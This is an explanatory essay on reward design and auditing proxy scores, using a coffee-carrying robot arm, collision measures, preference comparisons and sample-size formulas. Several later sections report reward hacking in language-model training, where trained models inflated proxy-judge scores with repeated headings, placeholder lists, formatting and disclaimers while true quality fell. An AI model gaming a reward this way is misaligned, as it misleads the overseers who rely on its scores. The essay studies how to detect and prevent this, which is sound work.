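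Suppose the coffee robot's designer cares about damage to the laptop and stains on the desk. Stains depend on how much coffee spills, and damage depends on both that amount and the cup's distance from the laptop.

| Outcome | Cost of measuring it |
|---|---|
| Damage to the laptop | 10 |
| Stains on the desk | 4 |
| Size of the spill | 3 |
| Distance from the laptop | 1 |

Measuring damage and stains directly would cost 14, while measuring the spill and the distance covers both for 4. This also helps prevent double counting, because a shared cause like the spill enters the score only once.

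The easier measurements are enough only if the graph is right. If the arm can also damage the laptop by snagging its cable, they will miss that damage. Even a complete graph doesn't guarantee a good score, because distance from the laptop matters only if coffee spills, and no additive score can represent that interaction using only those two measurements. The method also shifts the score from results towards their causes whenever the causes are easier to measure, which can bring back the error of rewarding a means.

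### Peak acceleration as a measure of collisions

One of Shi and Knox's examples fails the preference check. For the objective "minimise collisions", they suggest measuring peak acceleration or jerk (how quickly acceleration changes). Hitting a wall causes a large deceleration, but so does an emergency stop that prevents a collision.

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second when a 30-kilogram child runs into the road 20 metres ahead. If the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops after about 14 metres. If it brakes at only 3 metres per second squared, it hits the child at about 10 metres per second. The impact slows a 1.5-tonne car by about 0.2 metres per second. If the impact lasts a tenth of a second, it adds 2 metres per second squared to the car's deceleration, for a peak of 5.

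| Action | Peak deceleration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes hard | 8 m/s² | Stops 6 metres short |
| Brakes gently | 5 m/s² | Hits the child |

The measure ranks the collision above the emergency stop. Shi and Knox recognise that optimisers can exploit measures like this and recommend using several, chosen so that behaviour must come close to the real objective to do well on all of them. Adding the smallest distance to a pedestrian would help, although the result would still depend on the weights. A simulator can usually detect collisions directly, so the designer could count them and use acceleration only for passenger comfort. Using acceleration for both could also count the same hard stop twice, because Shi and Knox measure discomfort by passenger satisfaction, which hard braking also lowers.

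### Weights from comparisons

In the third stage, a person compares pairs of options, and each answer rules out some of the possible weights. Suppose there are two features, more of each is better, and the weights are w₁ and w₂. If the person prefers (3, 1) to (1, 2), then

3w₁ + w₂ ≥ w₁ + 2w₂, so 2w₁ ≥ w₂

If the person also prefers (1, 3) to (2, 1), then

w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 2w₁ + w₂, so 2w₂ ≥ w₁

After these two answers, w₁/w₂ must lie between 0.5 and 2. Comparing (2, 1) with (1, 2) would then show whether the ratio is above or below 1.

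The designer may not need more precise weights. If the available options are (4, 4), (5, 1) and (1, 5), they score 12, 7 and 11 with weights of 1 and 2 (a ratio of 0.5), and 12, 11 and 7 with weights of 2 and 1 (a ratio of 2). Each score changes linearly as the weights move between these two settings, so (4, 4) scores highest at every ratio from 0.5 to 2.

With more features, each answer cuts the region of possible weights along a plane. Shi and Knox choose questions whose planes pass close to the middle of the remaining region, so either answer removes a large part of it. The number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features, and making the weights 100 times more precise adds a fixed number of questions per feature.

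Their program invents the options in each question, so it can ask about any trade-off it needs. This can be harder with real options. Katz and colleagues found that choosing the most informative pair of simulated drives could leave people comparing a car that repeatedly hit another vehicle with one that left the road and drove backwards. They instead paired drives that were each the best for some plausible set of weights, which made the choices more realistic but less informative.

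Shi and Knox's program skips any trade-off that earlier answers have settled, so the answers can never contradict each other, but they can still be wrong. If the true ratio is 1.5 and the person mistakenly chooses (1, 2) over (2, 1), the method limits the ratio to between 0.5 and 1, and no later question can restore the correct value. A method that treats each answer as probabilistic evidence could recover from the error.

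Shi and Knox report no experiments or user study, so it is unknown whether people could follow the three stages or would end up with better scores. The available user evidence comes from tests of other tools.

### Measuring agreement with a person's ranking

Once a score exists, a designer can compare its ranking of some examples with a person's. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure for this called the *trajectory alignment coefficient*. It is a version of Kendall's rank correlation that allows for ties:

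(A − D) / √((A + D + T₁)(A + D + T₂))

A is the number of pairs with the same order by score as in the person's ranking, and D is the number with the opposite order. T₁ is the number of pairs tied only by score, and T₂ is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

In their example, a safe drive earns 10 points, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option is a gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash, so it averages 4 points. The score ranks the gamble above the parked car, but most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

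In the original coffee example, the coefficient is −1 because the score orders all three pairs of paths the opposite way from the person. The designer could have found the problem before the arm moved by asking the person to rank those paths.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, using the small food-and-water world from Booth and colleagues' experiment. The participants saw 12 example runs ranked by an expert's preference, then repeatedly chose which of two reward functions would train a better system.

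| Information | Correct choices | Workload, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| With the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| With the coefficient and a chart of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

More than half of the participants did no better than guessing when they saw only the reward functions. But this was an easy test of the coefficient. The "expert" ranking came from the true measure of success, so it contained no human mistakes, and participants chose between finished reward functions instead of designing their own.

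A second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used a harder task. Eleven practitioners set eight weights for a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. One of the researchers, serving as the expert, had watched pairs of landings and chosen the better one in each. All the participants could see how their current weights scored both landings in each pair, and six also saw the coefficient.

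Systems trained with those six people's weights landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other five people's. The groups were small, and results varied widely within them. The reported average and standard error for the group of five are both 0.20, which is possible only if one person's weights worked nearly every time and the other four people's almost never did. The study is therefore evidence that the coefficient helps, but gives little indication of how much. Choosing weights also remained slow, since participants who saw the coefficient still changed them 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

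Muslimani and colleagues also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. On three simulated control tasks, this worked at least as well as the usual training method. However, the coefficient is no longer an independent check once a model has been trained to maximise it, so a designer who uses this method should keep some comparisons out of training for testing.

The coefficient also weights every pair equally, so ranking a crash above a parked car lowers it no more than swapping two nearly identical drives. Like Spearman's correlation, it can be close to 1 even when the score selects the wrong option. The designer should check how many pairs the score gets wrong and which ones, especially near the top of its ranking.

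### Comparing two reward functions

Other measures compare reward functions directly, without a person's ranking. The best known are EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) and the later STARC family. They ignore differences that can't affect which policy is best. For example, doubling every reward in one function doesn't change its distance from another.

A small EPIC distance between a proxy and the true reward limits how much true reward can be lost by using the best policy for the proxy. Unlike EPIC distances, STARC distances take into account how actions change the environment. *STARC* (2023) reports experiments in which STARC distances tracked the worst possible loss much more closely than EPIC distances did.

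A distance between reward functions needs two of them to compare, so the designer must have a reference reward that represents the goal. A designer who can write down that reference often doesn't need a proxy. Distances are useful when the reference exists but is impractical to optimise, or when researchers set the true reward themselves to test a learning method. The trajectory alignment coefficient uses a person's ranking of examples instead of a reference, but it applies only to those examples.

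### The written score as evidence

Even after these checks, the designer may have tested the score only in familiar situations. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the score as evidence about what its designer wants, rather than as a complete definition. If two scoring rules would have led to the same behaviour in every situation the designer tested, the designer's choice between them doesn't show which is correct.

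Suppose the designer of the coffee score tested it only on desks without laptops, and the score deducts 10 points per metre. The true penalty for carrying coffee over a laptop might be 0 or 100 points. Either penalty would have produced the same paths in the tests, so the robot has to consider both when it encounters a laptop.

| Path | Score if the penalty is 0 | Score if the penalty is 100 |
|---|---|---|
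| Over the laptop, 0.8 m | −8 | −108 |
| Around the laptop, 1.2 m | −12 | −12 |

A robot that maximises the score as written goes over the laptop, while one that chooses the path with the best worst case goes around it and loses at most 4 points.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid. The designer had written a score for dirt, grass and a target but had never considered lava, which covered 5% of the test maps. Robots that used the score as evidence of the designer's goal entered the lava less often than robots that followed it literally.

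In a harder version of the experiment, the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 raw measurements of each square. The method still worked well if the designer's score used those measurements directly. All the robots did worse if a program first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target and the score used those labels. Robots that took the score literally did worse because the program sometimes labelled lava as the target. Robots that used the score as evidence found it harder to infer what the designer might have wanted, because no weighted sum of the raw measurements reproduces the labels exactly.

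The method also requires that the rewards the robot considers include the true one, or something close to it. A robot that plans for the worst case avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would need to ask their designers further questions.

### Asking about neglected features

A robot can choose its questions by looking for gaps in what people have taught it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues look for these gaps in features that vary widely between demonstrations. Suppose someone guides a robot's arm along five paths, and the cup it holds always tilts by 2 or 3 degrees while its distance from a laptop ranges from 4 to 25 centimetres. The person was evidently careful about tilt. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about the laptop. The demonstrations alone don't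 show which is true.

The method takes four steps:

1. A language model removes candidate features that are unlikely to matter for the task.
2. The robot compares how much each remaining feature varies with simulations in which someone did or didn't control it.
3. It names the features that the person probably neglected, for example by saying that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop.
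4. The person gives new demonstrations with those features in mind. The robot relies mainly on these for the neglected features and on the original demonstrations for the others.

Merker and colleagues tested this with twelve people and a real robot arm, scoring the quality of the resulting paths from 0 (the worst available) to 1 (the best). New demonstrations raised quality by an average of 0.021 when the robot named the neglected feature. They lowered it by 0.018 when people got no guidance and by 0.016 when people only watched the robot's current behaviour first. The effect was statistically clear but small. The robot always named the correct feature, so the study tested the value of an accurate explanation, not the robot's ability to identify the neglected feature.

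Demonstrating a task again can be tiring, so in *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues replaced the new demonstrations with comparisons between two paths. The robot keeps what it has learned about well-covered features, discards its estimates for neglected ones and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then asks for the comparison that should most reduce its remaining uncertainty.

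In simulation, the paths chosen after five questions scored 13% higher on average than those chosen with a standard method. In a study of 12 people, this choice of starting assumptions and an explanation of what to focus on each improved the results, and using both improved them most. Participants rated the physical effort at 3.8 out of 100, compared with 31.7 among people who gave new demonstrations in the earlier study. The difference in overall workload was not statistically significant.

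The explanations can also cause a problem. When the robot had only one neglected feature to learn, its performance in simulation rose over the first few questions and then declined. The simulated person considered only the feature that the robot had named, so the answers didn't show how to balance it against the others. One real participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature. A designer who wants to learn how people trade one feature against another has to let them consider both.

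If the robot misdiagnoses a feature as one that someone neglected, it discards a good estimate and has to learn it again.

### Missing features and unseen options

Merker and colleagues' robot can ask only about features on its list of candidates. Shi and Knox's comparisons have a similar limit, because they describe each option by its feature values. Someone choosing between (3, 1) and (1, 2) cannot see that one of the paths passes over a laptop.

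Showing people the actual paths can reveal what the features leave out. Anyone who watched a robot arm carry coffee over a laptop that the objective omits would prefer the longer path around it. When a person prefers an option that scores no better on any feature and worse on at least one, the designer should suspect a missing or badly measured feature. Designers should also show people options with the same feature values, since a strong preference between them suggests the same problem.

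A designer can also learn a reward without choosing the features first. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* describes a neural network that learns to score a person's demonstration above slightly altered versions of the same movement. The network still needs information about the laptop's position, and people have to teach it in situations where the laptop matters.

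A comparison can reveal a problem only if it appears in at least one of the examples. Muslimani and colleagues warn that examples from a narrow range of behaviour may hide errors elsewhere, and they recommend collecting runs from systems partly trained on different reward functions. In their small test environment, 12 varied runs gave nearly the same coefficients as 1,200. This suggests that a few varied runs may be enough to estimate overall agreement, but they could still miss rare errors.

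Suppose the score is far too high for one path in every 5,000. A random sample of 12 paths has about a one in 400 chance of including such a path, while a bank of 50,000 contains about ten. If their scores are inflated enough, the optimiser will select one of them, and the designer will probably be seeing such a path for the first time.

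## Testing the results during and after optimisation

A score that passed every check before optimisation can still fail on the options an optimiser selects, so the designer needs to test it again on those options.

The correlation between the proxy and the goal will usually be lower among the top-scoring options than among all options, even if the proxy is working as well as ever, so a lower correlation among the top scorers does not by itself show that the proxy is failing.

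### Why correlations fall at the top

Researchers who study admissions tests call this *range restriction*. A university learns how well applicants do in their studies only if it admits them. Those it admits all have high test scores, and differences between such similar scores predict little. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give a standard formula for working back from the admitted students to all applicants. In the other direction, it gives the correlation r to expect among the selected options:

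r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

Here ρ is the correlation among all options, and u is the standard deviation of the proxy scores among the selected options divided by their standard deviation among all options.

Suppose ρ is 0.8, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the designer looks only at the top 10%.

1. The cut-off is 1.2816 standard deviations above the mean, and the average score above it is 1.7550.
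2. The variance of the scores above the cut-off is 1 + 1.2816 × 1.7550 − 1.7550², or about 0.169, so u is about 0.411.
3. The top of the formula is 0.8 × 0.411 = 0.329, and the bottom is √(0.36 + 0.64 × 0.169) = 0.684.
4. The correlation is 0.329/0.684, or about 0.48.

For the top 1%, u is about 0.311 and the correlation is about 0.38. The same cause may partly explain the weak correlation among low-cost chip placements.

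### Telling range restriction from a broken proxy

The formula assumes that the goal rises with the proxy along a straight line and that the scatter around the line is the same everywhere. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, describe these as conditions for using it. A designer can also use them to test whether the proxy still works at the top of its range. If it does, the slope and the scatter will be the same there as elsewhere, although the correlation will be lower.

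| Options | Correlation | Slope | Average goal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Top 10% by proxy | 0.48 | 0.8 | 1.40 |
| Top 1% by proxy | 0.38 | 0.8 | 2.13 |

If the proxy is broken, the slope flattens or turns negative, and the average goal value stops rising. Measuring the slope takes a fair number of tests. Testing 100 options from the top 1% gives a standard error of about 0.19, which is small enough to distinguish a slope of 0.8 from 0 but not from 0.5.

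*Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) compared automatic measures of summaries with human ratings and found that, on two datasets, the correlations became negative among the systems that people rated highest. This is more worrying than a weak correlation because range restriction alone can't turn a positive correlation negative, although chance can in a small group.

Selection can also make individual features look useless. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated 1,000 applicants whose test scores and school grades were unrelated, and admitted the top 20% by the sum of the two. Among those admitted, test scores and grades had a correlation of −0.71, because anyone with a low value on one needed a high value on the other to get in. The test's correlation with later success fell from 0.57 to 0.37. A designer who looked only at winning paths might similarly conclude that clearance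 hardly matters and remove it from the score.

When checking the score against the intended result, the designer should also compare only options that compete with each other. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), a language model scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference ratings overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because much of the agreement was about which prompts got good answers. Picking the highest-scoring answer to each prompt gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. For a robot arm, the relevant correlation is the one among paths across the same desk.

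### Tracking the goal as the search gets stronger

A more direct test follows the goal itself at several levels of optimisation:

1. Choose the levels, such as the best of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 paths, or every twentieth step of training.
2. At each level, collect the options the optimiser would deliver for the same set of tasks.
3. Measure the goal on each one. If that is impossible, use a costlier measure that researchers have tested against the goal.
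4. Plot the proxy and the goal against the level.
5. If the proxy keeps rising while the goal levels off or falls, go back to the best level or revise the score.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested language models while training them on medical and science questions. A cheap model marked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was a weighted sum of the criteria met. Every 20 steps, the cheap model and a stronger one that cost 20 times as much graded answers to questions outside the training data. On medical questions, the scores from both graders rose until about step 240, when the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2%. That score then fell while the cheap grader's rose to 72%.

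A judge that is always too strict by the same amount would lower its whole curve but couldn't make it turn down, so the direction of the two curves is better evidence than the gap between them. The stronger judge's errors might still change as the answers change, so Yang and colleagues also read the late answers, which were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

On science questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% and averaged 50.4% over steps 400 to 600. Stopping at the peak would have avoided a drop of about 17 points, or slightly less, since the highest of 30 noisy measurements is probably a little too high.

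The goal doesn't always fall. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small language models on learned reward models and checked them every 10 steps with two larger ones. They calculated the share of the proxy's gain that the better measure did not confirm:

1 − (gain in better measure) / (gain in proxy)

By the end of training this share was between 41% and 66%, but the better measure had mostly levelled off instead of falling. In one run the better measure peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat, so a designer waiting for a clear fall would have let the run finish. Calculating the share separately for each interval between checks would reveal the plateau, because the share approaches 100% there.

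The first check also has to come early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a legal reasoning model's accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of a 476-step run, while its proxy reward rose.

### How many samples a test needs

Small samples can easily miss a reversal. If the designer tests two levels on the same desks, the number of desks needed is

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (s/δ)² ≈ 7.85 × (s/δ)²

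Here δ is the smallest fall worth detecting, and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two results on the same desk. The number 1.960 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall of size δ.

Suppose people rate each delivery from 0 to 10 and s is 2. Detecting a fall of 1 point takes 32 desks, and detecting a fall of half a point takes 126. The formula also implies that 100 pairs can detect a difference of 0.28 standard deviations, which matches the figure *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gives for its own tests.

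When each result is either a success or a failure, s² is approximately the share of desks on which the two levels have different results. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that desks with the same result at both levels carry no information about which level is better. If 20% of desks differ, detecting a fall of 10 percentage points takes 7.85 × 0.2/0.1², or 157 desks. Detecting a fall of 5 points takes 628 desks.

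*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a common mistake with sample-size calculators gives only half the number needed. In its example, which compares success rates of 65% and 60%, the correct number is 1,028. A designer with a fixed budget can use the formula in reverse to find the smallest fall in success rate the test can detect and, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) suggests, decide whether the test is worth running.

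Testing more levels creates more chances of a false alarm. With four comparisons, the designer can allow each a 1.25% chance of a false alarm, which raises the 7.85 to about 11.2.

If n trials pass without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 3/n. At any higher rate, n trials would produce at least one accident more than 95% of the time. Showing that accidents happen in fewer than one in 1,000 deliveries therefore takes about 3,000 trials without one.

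### Three stress tests

To test the weights, the designer halves and doubles each one, runs the optimiser again and compares the chosen options. If the choice changes but the goal value doesn't, the exact weights hardly matter. If both change, the designer needs better evidence about the weights. A choice can still be bad even if it stays the same when the weights change. In the original coffee example, the upright curve spills the coffee, but it remains the chosen option until the penalty on length rises from 10 to 27.5 points per metre.

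Yang and colleagues built a similar disturbance into training by ignoring a random subset of the criteria at each step. With about half ignored, the average score on science questions late in training was 57.4% instead of 50.4%. That is still far below the ordinary method's peak of 67.5%, so the disturbance was not a substitute for stopping training in time.

The designer looks for options that have nearly equal scores but that people rate very differently, as with the morphed graph drawings. The score ignores or badly measures whatever makes people rate them differently.

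Wang and colleagues did the reverse, pairing answers of nearly equal quality whose proxy scores were far apart. A language model described the differences in 228 pairs. The higher-scoring answers tended to have more formatting, bullet points, closing summaries, lists of resources and disclaimers. The researchers then removed one such feature at a time and scored the text again. Formatting accounted for 35% of the unconfirmed gain in one system, but at most 4% in systems trained on a different reward model. A list of known flaws in one score may therefore be of little use for another score.

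A designer can hold a relevant measure out of the objective and watch whether it gets worse as the score improves. This measure should work differently from the proxy, because similar measures may share errors. Even reasonable-looking measures can conflict. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared two held-out evaluators from different model families. The evaluators' rankings correlated at 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

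### Combining several proxies

Designers can also put several proxies into the objective, in the hope that their errors will cancel out. This works only if the errors are different. If k equally accurate proxies have errors with an average correlation of c, their average is as accurate as

k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

independent proxies. Afrin and Shihab found that four evaluators were worth about 1.5. By this formula, c would be about 0.56, and no number of such evaluators would be worth more than 1.8 independent ones.

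In one test on 120 maths problems, a program used evaluators' scores to choose among 32 answers to each problem. When it averaged the scores of five evaluators, the score overstated the chosen answer's quality by 0.107 less than when it used a single evaluator. The share of correct choices rose by only 2.8 percentage points. With averaging, the program chose a correct answer on 10% of the problems, although one was available on about 37%. The model that wrote the answers was weak, so these figures may not apply to better models.

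Disagreement between proxies is also an unreliable warning sign. Five evaluators may agree because an answer is good or because all five overrate it by the same amount, and Afrin and Shihab prove that the two cases can't be distinguished from the scores alone. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that averaging approaches the best result as proxies are added if their errors average out to zero, but that shared flaws limit the gain.

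Training on a combination of scores has had mixed results at best. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the average score from four evaluators kept rising while accuracy on maths problems declined. Wang and colleagues trained a system on the lower of two proxy scores. Judges preferred its answers to the starting model's 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for a system trained in the ordinary way on one proxy.

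Occasional checks with the better measure helped more in the same experiment. When the researchers checked a random 20% of answers during training and penalised inflated scores, the figure rose to 71.4%. When they checked only 2% but made the penalties ten times as large, it was 67.2%. If the better measure can be applied to only some options, frequent checks with mild penalties seem to work better than rare checks with severe ones.

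### Limits of these tests

Wang and colleagues used separate judges for their final comparison because the better measure had affected training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that even measures used only to decide when to stop come under optimisation pressure.

Designers can cause this even when nothing is trained. Suppose someone tries 20 versions of a score that are all equally good and keeps the one with the best held-out result. On average, that version will look better than it is by about 1.9 times the standard deviation of the measurement error. The designer should therefore keep one set of tasks, and preferably one measure, for a single test at the end.

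Human ratings are noisy, and the format affects them. In Landesberg's study, a language model that scored answers separately gave ties in 59.8% of pairs and achieved 21% of the possible gain. Asking it which of two answers was better reduced ties to 3.9% and raised the gain to 61%. Kaufman and colleagues, by contrast, found that people judged districts more consistently in a full ranking than in pairs, so more than one format is worth trying.

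Human raters can also be misled. Because of the camera angle, judges thought the robot hand was grasping an object when it was not. Raters should see several views in random order, without the proxy scores. But they cannot see harm that takes months to develop, such as worn joints.

### An audit of the cup-carrying robot

Suppose the designer of the coffee robot starts with the original score, which penalises length and tilt and rewards clearance. The results in this example are invented. The designer counts a delivery as clean if no water spills from the cup and the arm doesn't touch a dummy laptop. A physical trial takes two minutes, which is far too slow to guide a search but fast enough for an audit.

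The designer wants to detect a fall of 10 percentage points and expects different results on about 20% of desks. That requires 157 desks, rounded up to 160. Testing five levels of search on each desk takes 800 trials, or about 27 hours of robot time. The designer also calculates the largest angle between the cup and the predicted surface of the water, a measure that is not in the score.

| Paths searched per desk | Average score | Clean deliveries | Average largest angle |
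|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −24 | 70% | 5.9° |
| 10 | −12 | 84% | 4.8° |
| 100 | −5 | 90% | 4.2° |
| 1,000 | 0 | 78% | 5.5° |
| 10,000 | 3 | 61% | 6.7° |

The score rises throughout, but clean deliveries peak at 100 paths. Between 100 and 1,000 paths, 26 desks change from clean to failed and 7 change the other way. The difference of 19 is about 3.3 times its standard error of √33, above the 2.5 needed with four comparisons. Range restriction can't explain this decline, because a working proxy would still improve deliveries on average. The held-out angle also gets worse at the same point.

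The designer could limit the search to 100 paths, but first looks for the cause. Halving and doubling the weights changes some paths, but the rate of clean deliveries in a 10,000-path search stays between 58% and 64%, so the weights are probably not the main problem.

Searching for paths with equal scores is more useful. It finds two paths, each 1.2 metres long with 15 centimetres of clearance and 2 degrees of tilt, so both score −1. One takes a bend with an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and the other with 0.5. Only the first causes a spill, as the upright curve did. Larger searches had been finding paths that kept the cup almost vertical through fast bends.

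The designer replaces tilt with the angle between the cup and the surface of the water. That angle is now part of the objective, so the audit needs a new held-out measure. A strip of paper inside the cup can record how high the water rises, including near-spills and waves that the simplified formula doesn't predict.

With the revised score, 71%, 86%, 93%, 96% and 95% of deliveries to 160 new desks are clean at the five levels, and the paper strips show no increase in near-spills. The last two levels differ by only two desks, which could easily be chance. The designer stops at 1,000 paths because the larger search brings no visible benefit.

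At that level, the arm never touched the dummy laptop in 160 trials, but the true contact rate could still be about 1.9%. At 20 deliveries a day, that would mean an accident every two or three days. The designer has the arm carry water past the dummy laptop until it has completed 3,000 deliveries without touching it, and checks the joints for wear along the way. The designer would need to repeat the audit after introducing a new cup, a faster arm or a larger search, because each can lead the optimiser to untested paths.
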